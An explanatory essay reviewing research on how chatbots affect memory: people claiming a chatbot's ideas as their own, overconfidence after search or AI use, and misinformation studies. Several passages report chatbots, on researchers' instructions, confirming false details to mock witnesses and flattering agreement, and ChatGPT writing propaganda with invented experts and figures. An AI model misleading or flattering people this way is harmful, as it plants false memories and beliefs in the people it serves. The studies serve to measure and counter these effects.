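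People who get news from a chatbot can forget two sources, the chatbot and the publications it drew on. If they remember sources as they do with social media and search engines, they will remember the chatbot better than the publications. Chatbot users also have fewer chances to see the publications' own pages. In 2026 the Reuters Institute found that 10% of people across the countries it surveyed used chatbots for news each week. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source, against 19% for search engines. Much of that gap exists because fewer people use chatbots than search engines for news.

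Someone who reads an AI summary on a search page may correctly remember seeing the information on Google without knowing that an AI wrote it.

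## Ideas and sentences written with a chatbot

Someone who writes with ChatGPT, taking its suggestions and pasting in its sentences, may remember the chatbot's contribution as their own. This mistake is harder to correct than thinking a fact from ChatGPT came from Wikipedia, because it leaves the person with no outside source to check.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured how often people make this mistake. They tested memory for an AI source after several days, whereas most experiments on AI sources so far have waited only minutes.

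### Forty ideas and a test six days later

The researchers recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain through an online platform. About three quarters used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans or how students can divide the work on a group essay, and entered five ideas of one to three words each for every problem. On alternate problems, participants used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which appeared beside the form. On the others, the researchers locked the chatbot and disabled pasting.

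Once participants had all 40 ideas, they wrote a sentence explaining each one, again using the chatbot for half of them. One participant, for example, took the idea of "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot and then wrote, without its help, about buildings and roads that withstand floods and storms.

A little over six days later, on average, participants saw their 40 sentences again, without the short ideas, mixed with 20 sentences they had never seen. Each sentence appeared next to the problem it addressed. Participants said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Nobody had told them there would be a memory test, and fewer than 10% guessed at the start of the second session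 that it would be about remembering their earlier work.

| Who supplied what | Recognised the solution | Named the idea's source correctly | Confidence about the idea's source | Named the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 98% | 92.4% | 85 | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 97% | 37.7% | 80 | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 95% | 64.0% | 80 | 80.0% |
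| AI for both | 88% | 79.3% | 79 | 89.2% |

The percentages are estimates from a regression that allows for differences in memory between participants. The most surprising is 37.7%, because random guessing would have given 50%. When the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, participants credited themselves with the idea about 60% of the time.

Participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 for these ideas, and it was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. For ideas they had both thought of and written up alone, the gap was about 11 points.

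Zindulka and colleagues also report this result as odds. The odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower when participants wrote their own sentence from a chatbot's idea than when they worked entirely alone. The success rate fell by 55 percentage points, from 92.4% (odds of about 12 to 1) to 37.7% (about 0.6 to 1).

Participants did better at identifying who had written the sentences. Their scores were about 12 points lower when they had used the chatbot for only one of the two steps, but almost as high when they had used it for both as when they had used it for neither. However, the sentence was on the screen, so they could judge it by its style, and 58% said afterwards that tone, grammar, length or spelling sometimes helped them decide. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people who try to spot AI-written text usually succeed only 50% to 55% of the time, so style alone could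 not have produced scores of 80% to 90%. This is reasonable, though telling a chatbot's sentences from one's own is presumably easier than telling them from a stranger's. Participants may therefore have identified some of the sentences by their style rather than from memory.

Participants also remembered working on sentences they had never seen. They claimed 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about their own eight problems, even though each contained an invented name, such as "AquaClean" for a kind of kelp that collects microplastics. They claimed 18% of the sentences about problems that were new to them. The researchers had deliberately chosen obvious solutions for the new problems, so participants may have been judging mainly by topic.

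At the end, participants estimated how many items they had sorted correctly. On average, they overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For example, a typical person who correctly sorted the ideas behind 40 of the 60 items would have claimed about 45. That overestimate is modest, but people who rated themselves higher on ideas were not reliably better at the task, so self-ratings are a poor measure of how well people remember who thought of what.

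### Thirty-five ideas in a hundred

These scores mix remembering with guessing, so Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a processing-tree model to separate the two. When participants recognised a solution, they remembered the source of its idea with a probability of 0.39. When they did not remember, they guessed "with AI" with a probability of 0.43 and "on my own" with 0.57.

For an idea that came from the chatbot, the chance of forgetting the source is 1 − 0.39, or 0.61. Multiplying this by the 0.57 chance of then guessing "on my own" gives 0.35. So people credit themselves with about 35 of every 100 AI-assisted ideas that they recognise. The same calculation for the other kinds of error gives:

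| | Source remembered | AI-assisted, credited to oneself | Own work, credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 0.39 | 35% | 26% |
| Sentences | 0.62 | 15% | 23% |

People were more likely to claim the chatbot's ideas as their own than to credit the chatbot with theirs. With sentences, they were more likely to credit the chatbot with their own, because people who had forgotten who wrote a sentence guessed "AI" 60% of the time. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that a bare idea feels like one's own thought, while a fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would write. Anyone who had to declare their AI use from memory would therefore report some help they never had and omit some they did.

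The 35% is an average over cases that differed widely. The model uses a single probability of remembering an idea's source, whoever wrote the sentence. In the first table, however, participants credited themselves with about 60% of the chatbot's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves and about 20% when the chatbot had written it. The model also failed a statistical check on how the answers to individual items varied together. Zindulka and colleagues think this is because some solutions carry stronger clues to their source than others, and they caution that the estimates describe average behaviour, not the precise probability for any one idea.

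### Why mixed work is hardest to remember

People remember material better when they produced it themselves, which is known as the generation effect. The first column of the table shows this effect, as participants recognised 98% of the solutions they had worked out alone and 88% of those for which the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence.

People usually take a memory of mental effort as a sign that a thought was their own. This is correct when they both thought of an idea and wrote it up. When they pasted both the idea and the wording from a chatbot, they have little effort to remember, so they correctly attribute the idea to the chatbot. But someone who takes an idea from a chatbot and then works out how to explain it will remember thinking about the idea, and can easily mistake that for having come up with it.

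Psychologists studied this mistake long before chatbots as unconscious plagiarism, in which a person presents someone else's idea as their own without realising it. Brown and Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting ideas, and later each tries to recall only their own.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, added a step in between. Students in groups of four took turns suggesting unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button, until each had suggested four uses for each object. Immediately afterwards, for a quarter of the group's ideas, each student wrote three improvements to each idea that would make the student more likely to use it. For another quarter, they wrote three improvements for an older person, and for a third, they only imagined and rated each idea. They did not see the remaining quarter again.

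A week later, the 27 students who returned tried to write down their own ideas. They wrongly included an average of 0.26 ideas that other people had suggested and they had not seen again, 0.50 that they had imagined, and about 1.4 that they had improved, whoever the improvements were for. They correctly recalled about 2.4 ideas of their own from each set of improved ideas, so more than a third of the improved ideas they claimed belonged to someone else. In a second experiment, 29 students suggested improvements to their university and city instead of uses for a brick. The difference was smaller, with students wrongly claiming 1.6 ideas after improving them and about 0.6 otherwise.

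Perfect and Stark wondered whether people claim ideas because they have adapted them to their own lives, for example by picturing a painted brick holding open their own front door. But improving an idea for an older person had the same effect, so this doesn't seem to be the reason. In their earlier experiments, reviewed in the same paper, students who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim them more often, so the added detail was not responsible. Believing that a panel had judged an idea excellent rather than satisfactory also made no difference. However, improving an idea once could triple the number of wrongly claimed ideas, and improving it twice could multiply the number by as much as 13.

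Wanting to be honest does not seem to prevent this mistake either. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, offered a second set of participants money to avoid claiming other people's ideas, but improving the ideas also misled this group into thinking they were their own. A university or employer that asks people to declare AI help carefully may therefore get more honest answers that are no more accurate, although nobody has tried this incentive with a chatbot's ideas.

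Writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea is much like improving another student's idea, and in both cases people can later mistake the idea for their own. This is good evidence that the effort of working on an idea is at least partly responsible. The students claimed some of the ideas a week later even though they had heard them from people in the same room. A chatbot's suggestions might be even easier to claim because they come without a voice or a face. But Zindulka and colleagues compared working with a chatbot only to working alone, so their experiment cannot show whether people forget a chatbot's contribution more easily than a colleague's.

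The design of the memory test may also explain some of the difficulty with mixed work. Participants saw the sentence but not the idea, so people who had forgotten where an idea came from could credit it to whichever source seemed to have written the sentence. This guess is right when the idea and the sentence came from the same source and wrong otherwise, and the scores for ideas in the first table follow that pattern.

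Guessing from the sentence cannot fully explain the mistakes about whose idea it was. When the idea and the sentence came from different sources, participants named the sentence's source correctly about 80% of the time. If they had always credited the idea to the same source, they would have got about 80% of these ideas wrong. But they got about 62% wrong when the idea was the chatbot's and 36% wrong when it was their own, so they must also have remembered something about the ideas or leaned towards crediting themselves. The students in the brick experiments could not guess this way because they saw only the name of the object. Showing people the short ideas instead of the sentences would reveal how much guessing from the sentence contributed.

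Based on their results, Zindulka and colleagues recommend that people who have to rely on memory do a piece of work either entirely alone or entirely with AI, and that writing software keep a record of who contributed what. But if the advantage of consistent work comes partly from guessing, then to that extent consistency makes people's guesses right without helping them remember. Participants also recognised fewer of the solutions they had made entirely with the chatbot than of any other kind of solution, so using it for everything is a poor way to remember what one has done.

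### From ideas to beliefs

A participant could remember coming up with "promote eco-friendly materials" as an idea for reducing plastic waste without believing that it would work, and nothing in the experiment depended on whether a chatbot's idea was true. It is plausible that people would also claim a chatbot's factual statements as their own, but this is an inference. For example, someone might read in a chatbot's answer that a company's sales fell because of a price rise, then explain this to colleagues in their own words, much as some participants put a chatbot's idea into a sentence of their own. A month later, they might remember the explanation as their own analysis.

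The chatbot condition also differed from ordinary writing. Participants could paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it but could not type anything into the form themselves, a rule meant to ensure that they used its output. People normally rewrite what a chatbot gives them, and if effort is what misleads them, rewriting should make its sentences feel more like their own. Pasting is also distinctive, which may have helped participants remember which parts came from the chatbot. People may therefore make more mistakes about where sentences came from in daily life than participants did here.

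In another respect, the restriction may have exaggerated the mistakes. Participants could write whatever they liked in the chat, so one could have proposed an idea there, asked the chatbot to phrase it neatly and pasted the result. The researchers would have counted this idea as made with AI, and counted it as an error if the participant later remembered coming up with it alone.

Another limit is that the researchers tested memory only once, about a week later, so nobody knows whether participants could have named the right source an hour after finishing, or how much worse they would have done after six months. Stark and Perfect found in earlier work that people claimed even more of the ideas they had improved as their own when the test came later, which suggests the errors would grow.

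People can also leave out an acknowledgement of AI even when they remember using it. Zindulka and colleagues mention work by Draxler and colleagues (2024), who found that people felt little ownership of text that AI had written for them, yet refrained from naming AI as its author. To an outside observer, these people look the same as those who have forgotten that AI wrote the text.

### Mistaking Google's knowledge for one's own

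People can take credit for information they have only looked up. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments on this with 1,917 participants. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes each experiment.

In the first experiment, some people answered ten general knowledge questions with Google and others answered them unaided. The Google users got more right and afterwards rated their own memory more highly. In the third experiment, participants saw the correct answers and then predicted how they would do on a second test without Google. Those who had used Google on the first test expected to do better than the others but did not.

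These people had not forgotten their source, since they had used Google a few minutes earlier. They seem to have taken a good score as a sign of their own ability, as the girls who judged suicide notes did with an invented score. The fourth experiment supports this. Ward told some people who had worked unaided that they had got eight out of ten answers right, whatever their real score. Those who believed the score were as confident in their memory as the people who had used Google.

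Ward also had some participants write down their own answer before searching. They were less confident in their abilities than those who simply searched, and expected to do worse on a future test. When the results took 25 seconds to appear, people who used Google were no more confident than people who worked without it. The likely reason is that Google usually responds before people have finished searching their own memory, so they don't find out that the answer isn't there unless they have to stop and try first.

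Only the eighth experiment asked people where their answers had come from. Participants answered 50 questions from their own knowledge, with Google, or with a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They then saw these questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users were less accurate at this than Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with something they had found online. Prior knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since some people in both groups must have known some of the answers already. Ward thinks that reading through the surrounding text on a page reminds people that they are learning something from outside, while a quick answer from Google feels like knowing it.

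*Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (Akgun and Toker, 2025) found a similar change among 164 American students, who rated their ability to think, remember and find information higher when they could use search tools than when they could not. The ratings rose most among students who had started low. Some of that rise would happen anyway, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time.

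Akgun and Toker also describe an earlier finding that seems to point the other way. Sparrow and colleagues (2011) found that when people expected to have access to information later, they remembered where to find it better than the information itself. But those participants were remembering where information was stored so that they could get it again. People who already know a fact, or think they do, don't have that reason to remember where it came from.

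### The same confusion with chatbots

*Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on people who keep asking AI for more information, predicts that chatbots will make the confusion worse. It argues that generative AI, unlike a search engine, turns information into fluent language that resembles the user's own reasoning. The Google experiments could equally support the opposite prediction. A chatbot's answer often takes several seconds to appear and surrounds the fact with explanation, which makes it more like the slow version of Google or the Wikipedia page. Getting an answer in a conversation may also remind people that the knowledge belongs to someone or something else.

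The most direct test so far favours the second prediction. *Mind or Machine?* (Hamilton, Ward and Yao, 2025) reports two experiments in which people looked up information by questioning a digital agent in conversation. Using a search engine makes people rate their own minds more highly, but using an agent did not. In the second experiment, people who used an agent with humanlike features may even have rated themselves lower than people who thought about the questions on their own. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that conversational agents seem to clarify the boundary between one's own knowledge and outside knowledge.

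This is reassuring about one kind of confusion, but the data date from 2023 or earlier, before today's chatbots. The experiments also measured how people rated their own minds, not whether they could later say which answers had come from the agent. People can rate their memory no higher after using a chatbot and still forget, a week later, which facts it supplied.

Studies of newer chatbots have found that people do become overconfident about the task at hand. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who used a language model scored about three points above a normal baseline but overestimated their own performance by about four points. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* (2025), Robin Welsch, who also worked on the experiment with the 40 ideas, attributes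 such overestimates to people handing all the thinking to the AI, which leaves them few clues about how well they are doing.

People can be wrong in the same way about how well they understand something. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people learned with a standard chatbot or with one of three versions that made them do more of the thinking, for example by giving hints instead of complete answers. Those who used the standard chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

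Hamilton and colleagues asked people about their minds in general, while people in the newer experiments were asked how well they had done or how much they had learned on a particular task, so the results do not contradict each other. A person can think they did well on a test with ChatGPT's help without thinking they have become cleverer. The newer experiments did not test whether people remember which answers came from the chatbot either. A simple way to find out would be to repeat Ward's eighth experiment with a chatbot instead of Google and add a week's delay.

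Some evidence suggests how to reduce the confusion. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely became more confident even when some of its advice was wrong, and showed more self-serving attribution, taking credit for good results and blaming something else for bad ones. Students randomly assigned to a version with a reflection step accepted less of the wrong advice and showed less of this bias. Writing down one's own answer before searching Google had a similar effect. In both cases, a pause made people more realistic about their own contribution. Pausing might also help them remember that contribution correctly later, by giving them a separate memory of what they thought before they saw the answer, but neither experiment tested this.

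## False details from a chatbot that interviews witnesses

Witnesses can remember seeing a detail that someone only mentioned to them after the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have studied it for fifty years, mostly using written questions, human interviewers and other witnesses. Since 2024, researchers at the MIT Media Lab have tested whether chatbots and AI-edited pictures have the same effect.

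### Smashed or hit

In the early 1970s the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her student John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question said the cars had "smashed into" each other than when it said they had "hit" each other. A week later, those who had read "smashed" were also more likely to say they had seen broken glass, although there was none in the film.

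*The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that hundreds of later experiments followed. Researchers show people an event, give them a false detail about it, and then ask what they remember of the event. People have remembered a yield sign where there was a stop sign, and a brown jacket on a thief who wore a green one. People accept false details more readily when they come long after the event, because the original memory has faded. In a 1996 experiment with a film of a burglary and police chase, people accepted false details more often after encountering them three times rather than once, and more often still if the repetitions came in different forms, such as writing and speech.

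In all these cases people mistake the source of a detail, saying they saw something they only read or heard. Psychologists disagree about how this happens, and *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, lists three explanations. The false detail may overwrite the original memory, both may survive with the false one easier to recall, or people may remember both and misjudge where the false one came from. In a 2026 eyewitness experiment, *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, misleading information increased people's errors but did not reduce the number of correct details they recalled. This suggests that the original memory survives, though it does not show that people mixed up their sources.

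### The robbery interview

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues worked with Loftus to adapt the procedure for chatbots. They showed 200 adults a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a supermarket. Everyone then played Pac-Man for a few minutes to create a delay before the next step.

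Fifty participants had no interview. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. Fifty participants answered on a written form, fifty answered a scripted chatbot, and fifty answered a chatbot running on GPT-4. The researchers introduced both chatbots as police AI.

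The scripted chatbot went straight to the next question, while the generative one commented on each answer, and the researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, it replied that this was correct, that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and that such attention to detail was commendable. Another participant was not sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

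After another break, everyone answered questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions covered the suggested details, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Chan and colleagues counted any answer to these above the midpoint as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

| | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later | Confidence, same day | Confidence, a week later |
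|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are shares of the five suggested details, so 36.4% means that people accepted about 1.8 of the five on average. It does not mean that 36.4% of people were misled, although Chan and colleagues sometimes word it that way.

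On the same day, the generative chatbot produced reliably more false memories than either the survey or the scripted chatbot, which did not differ reliably. So asking the questions in a chat window seems to have added little, and most of the difference probably came from the generative chatbot's replies, which repeated the false detail, added to it and praised people for agreeing. Earlier research found that confirming a witness's answers also increases false memories in ordinary interviews. Chan and colleagues did not test a human interviewer who gave the same kind of replies, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot does more harm than a police officer would.

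The paper emphasises that the false memories lasted. The generative chatbot group's average stayed level, but the other groups' averages rose, so the gaps between it and them shrank. The gap with the survey group fell from about 15 percentage points to under 8 and was no longer statistically reliable. The gap with the scripted chatbot group was not reliable either. The gap with the group that had no interview fell from about 26 points to 16 and was still reliable.

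People who had no interview made twice as many errors after a week, even though nobody had asked them a misleading question. The test itself may have caused this, because someone asked on the first day whether they saw the robbers arrive by car might vaguely remember a car a week later. The generative group had read the same questions, so some of the false memories caused by the chatbot may have faded while the test created new ones, leaving the total unchanged.

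The paper's confidence figures don't by themselves show that the chatbot made people more confident in their false memories, as the paper reports. The researchers scored a false memory from 1 to 3, by how far the answer was above the midpoint. But several of the averages are below 1, which is possible only if they include people with no false memories, scored as 0. A higher average could therefore mean that people were surer of their false memories or that more people had one.

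### Articles and edited pictures

A chatbot may mix one false statement with several true ones in an ordinary conversation. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, then either did nothing more, read an AI-written summary of it, or discussed it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot were accurate for some participants and included false points for others.

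According to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (Hedrih, 2026), the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and the AI was GPT-4o. Each of the five groups had 36 people. Afterwards, participants said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and the other five were the false ones.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest true ones. The misleading summary also led to somewhat more false memories than the honest versions, but Hedrih notes that the difference could be due to chance. With 36 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that misleading summaries are harmless. The results do suggest that a conversation misleads people more than a summary, perhaps because a chatbot has more opportunity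 to repeat a false point or because people pay more attention when they have to reply. The experiment was not designed to test these explanations.

Unlike in the robbery study, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories. They had just read an accurate article, and the chatbot's version may have made them doubt it, whereas the police chatbot told people that its evidence supported them. This experiment tested people only once, immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether their doubts would have lasted longer than the false details.

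The same researchers tested AI-altered images and videos in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). Two hundred Americans looked through 24 images for two minutes and then played Pac-Man. Next, depending on their group, they saw the same images again, the same set with 12 images altered by AI, short AI-generated videos made from the originals, or videos made from the altered set. One edit made a bride smile and another added a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the original images, which were shown with the relevant part hidden.

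The researchers edited 12 images for some groups. On those images, people who saw the originals twice got an average of 2.3 details wrong, people who saw edited images got 3.8 wrong, and people who saw videos of edited images got 4.6 wrong. People who saw videos of the unedited images got 2.8 wrong, which was not reliably more than people who saw the originals twice.

The researchers had told participants that the second set would be filtered versions of the first, and labelled it as enhanced. People still mixed up the two sets, as the source monitoring framework would predict for nearly identical pictures seen a few minutes apart. Every group saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced the errors.

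### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

None of these experiments compared an AI source with a human one, but *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) reports three that did, with 296 people, mostly of student age. The three experiments studied memory conformity, in which one person's account changes what another reports. In an example from *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories*, a witness who saw a grey coat testifies that it was brown after hearing this from another witness.

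Participants looked at pictures of household scenes, some for 30 seconds and some for two minutes. They then answered questions with two options, such as whether the kettle in the kitchen was black or grey. On some questions, the computer underlined the option their partner had supposedly chosen. Half of the participants believed the partner was another person, and half believed it was an AI trained to interpret images. There was no partner, and in the first two experiments exactly half of the underlined answers were right.

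In the first experiment, participants followed their partner's answers more when they had read that the partner was right eight times out of ten than when they had read six out of ten. They did this to the same extent for an AI and a human partner. Compared with their own memory, they rated the AI as more reliable than the human partner, but there was no clear difference in how much they followed each.

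In the other two experiments, each answer included an estimate of how likely it was to be right. People followed confident answers more than doubtful ones, especially for scenes they had seen only briefly. This effect was again about equal for both partners. The only clear difference between the partners was in the third experiment, where shorter viewing time increased people's reliance on the human more than their reliance on the AI. With about 50 people per group, smaller differences could have gone unnoticed.

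Two other sources give similar evidence. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test. People later misremembered 77% of those words, and the robot had about as much influence as a person. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed two experiments in which a judge and an AI recommended different sentences for murder. Whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison made practically no difference in the experiment with 787 participants, and the result was inconclusive in the one with 860. Facts that made the crime more understandable, such as domestic violence against the defendant, mattered more than who gave the advice.

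So there is little sign that people absorb a detail more or less readily because it comes from an AI. But the comparison with Allan and colleagues is loose. Their participants could see the partner's answer on the screen while choosing their own, so they didn't have to remember where it came from. Someone who is unsure of an answer can sensibly take the advice of a partner who is right eight times out of ten, without any change in what they remember. The students in 2021 may also have pictured something quite different from ChatGPT, which did not exist yet, when they read about an AI.

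### Newer models and police reports

The chatbot studies used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models, but this matters less than it might seem because in the robbery interview the researchers told the model what to confirm. A newer model following the same instructions might write more convincing replies, but the mechanism would be the same. Changes in people may matter more. Chan and colleagues found that participants who were less used to chatbots formed more false memories, which suggests that people today might be harder to mislead. However, participants who were more familiar with AI technology in general also formed more, so this is uncertain. Nobody appears to have repeated the interview with a current model.

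The closest recent experiment is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026). Police forces increasingly use generative AI to draft incident reports, and the drafts can contain errors. The researchers gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report about it that was either accurate or contained false information, and then took memory tests.

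The false information made participants' memory worse and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers also tested two safeguards, asking participants to look for errors and showing them footage from the officer's body camera. The journal article describes these as largely effective, while *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, a conference summary of the work, describes the protection as partial. An officer who signs an AI draft the day after an incident is in a similar position to these participants, except that the officer was present at the incident.

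### Seen, read or guessed

People in the experiments with chatbots, edited pictures and simulated partners were not asked where a detail had come from, so the idea that they confused their sources is an inference. Chan and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation, and mainly for the rise in false memories among people who had a written interview or none.

The participant who reported seeing a tattoo may have come to remember one. But they may instead have guessed, or remembered that the chatbot mentioned it and decided that the police records must be right. The group with no interview accepted 10.8% of the false details on the same day, though no one had suggested them, which gives some idea of how often people guessed. Subtracting this from the generative group's 36.4% leaves about 26 points due to the interview, but doesn't show how much of that came from confusion and how much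 from trust. Participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy did not have reliably more false memories, which is slight evidence against trust as the explanation.

*Slip Through the Chat* and the picture experiment came closer, because they asked whether something had been in the original article or image. Someone who says yes to a point that only the chatbot made has attributed it to the wrong source, whatever the reason. Pat Pataranutaporn, who led both studies, worries about this kind of mistake. In MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie*, he suggests that a propagandist need not build a fake *New York Times* website, only convince people that they once read something there. But participants in both studies could answer only yes, no or unsure, so the researchers could not tell whether they also remembered getting the point from the chatbot.

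A better test would let people answer that a detail came from the video, the interview, both or neither. Researchers have already tested something similar with human sources. In one of the datasets that Xie reanalysed, 275 mock jurors in a sexual assault case took part in a simulated deliberation in which two scripted jurors introduced false details. The researchers then measured how many of these details each participant attributed to the trial itself. False details that favoured the prosecution had a clearer effect on what people remembered from the trial than on their views about guilt and the complainant's credibility. A witness who misremembers where a detail came from may do more damage than a juror who does, because the witness's account becomes the evidence on which others decide.

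## Warnings and corrections for AI-made misinformation

In the robbery interview, nobody warned participants about the chatbot or corrected its false details before testing their memory. But in daily life, AI systems such as ChatGPT display a warning that they can make mistakes, and fact-checkers correct some AI-made claims after they have spread.

Experiments with warnings also show how much it helps to know a source. People who have just read that an AI system wrote an article, and that such systems invent things, have not had time to forget the source. If the article sways them as much as it sways people who got no warning, remembering the source would not have protected them.

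Researchers have tried inoculation, which means warning people before they see the content and explaining how they may be misled, and debunking, which means correcting the content afterwards and explaining what was wrong and why. Most of the experiments described here come from two cooperating groups of psychologists, in Perth and Bristol, who use similar methods, so a weakness in those methods would affect many of the results.

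### An article signed by ChatGPT

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) for a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners end up benefiting everyone. They merged two of its answers and polished the result, as a propagandist might. They chose this subject because pilot tests suggested that people had heard of it but didn't know much about it or hold a firm view.

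In the first of two experiments, 603 American adults read one article each, in six groups of about 100. The control group read about the retirement of an invented radio host. The other five groups read the article on trickle-down economics, which was attributed to a person, Alex Kennedy, for one group and to ChatGPT for the other four. The instructions repeated the author's name twice in bold to make sure people noticed it.

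Three of the four ChatGPT groups also read something about AI. One read a passage that praised AI, citing the wealth of data behind chatbots and the safeguards their makers had added. Another read a 174-word inoculation, which explained that AI systems pick up human biases from their training data and can state falsehoods because they cannot tell accurate information from false. The third saw ChatGPT's disclaimer below the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

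After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated how much they agreed with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 10. One statement was that lower taxes on corporations and high earners would benefit all of society. Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information.

People who read the article under ChatGPT's name agreed with its message more than the control group did, by about 0.64 standard deviations, compared with about 0.45 for those who read it under Alex Kennedy's name. The difference between these two effects was not statistically reliable. Both figures are rough conversions of the published test statistics and assume groups of equal size.

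None of the three additions changed how much people agreed with ChatGPT's article. For each one, the data were nearly six times as likely if the text had no effect on agreement as if it had one. This is unsurprising for the passage praising AI, which did not raise trust in AI either. The disclaimer did not measurably change trust. The inoculation lowered trust in AI, but people who had read it still agreed with the article about as much as people who had not.

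### Adding a debunking

Spearing and colleagues suspected that inoculated readers had become more sceptical but could not tell what was wrong with the article. They therefore added a debunking to their second experiment, which had 620 participants.

ChatGPT wrote 20 misleading statements with invented experts, figures and quotations. The researchers tested these on a separate group of 59 people and added the seven most persuasive to the article. One cited an invented professor, Michael Roberts, who told an invented conference that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%, a figure that was also invented.

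The new inoculation was longer, at 301 words, and warned readers that AI tools can make up statistics and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The debunking came after the article and was only 77 words long. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and most of the evidence incorrect, and it summarised the usual criticisms of trickle-down economics, such as that it mainly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs.

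| What people read | Agreement above the control group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Article signed by Alex Kennedy | 0.66 |
| Article signed by ChatGPT | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT article after an inoculation | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT article followed by a debunking | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT article with both | 0.20 |

The figures are again rough conversions. Spearing and colleagues' own estimates of the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the debunking and 0.25 for the inoculation. The debunking's effect was statistically reliable, while the inoculation's fell just short (p = 0.071).

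The debunking and inoculation groups did not differ reliably from each other, and the data were about five times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, so the experiment doesn't show that debunking works and inoculation doesn't. Both measures may have had small effects, with the experiment large enough to confirm only the bigger one. The debunking also had less effect than retrospective corrections usually do. Spearing and colleagues cite an average effect of 0.82 from earlier research and suggest that their debunking was weaker because it didn't answer each of the seven arguments.

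People who got both the warning and the correction agreed with the article about 0.65 standard deviations less than people who got neither. This is close to the sum of the two separate effects, so the warning need not have made the correction work better. The group that got both was also the only one whose agreement was not reliably above the control group's. The claim in the paper's abstract that this "eliminated misinformation influence entirely" is stronger than the data allow. The remaining difference from the control group was 0.20 standard deviations, but with groups this size the true difference could be anything from zero to nearly half a standard deviation. The data were only about twice as likely if none of the article's influence remained as if some did, which is weak evidence that it was eliminated. Together, the two measures removed an estimated three quarters of the effect,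 and perhaps all of it.

In both experiments, readers agreed more when the text carried ChatGPT's name than when it carried Alex Kennedy's, by about 0.2 standard deviations, though neither difference was reliable by itself. Similarly, Allan and colleagues found that people followed an AI partner's answers about as much as a human partner's. But readers had little reason to trust Alex Kennedy, who was unknown to them, and they might have agreed more with a professor of economics than with ChatGPT.

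### Trusting AI less and agreeing anyway

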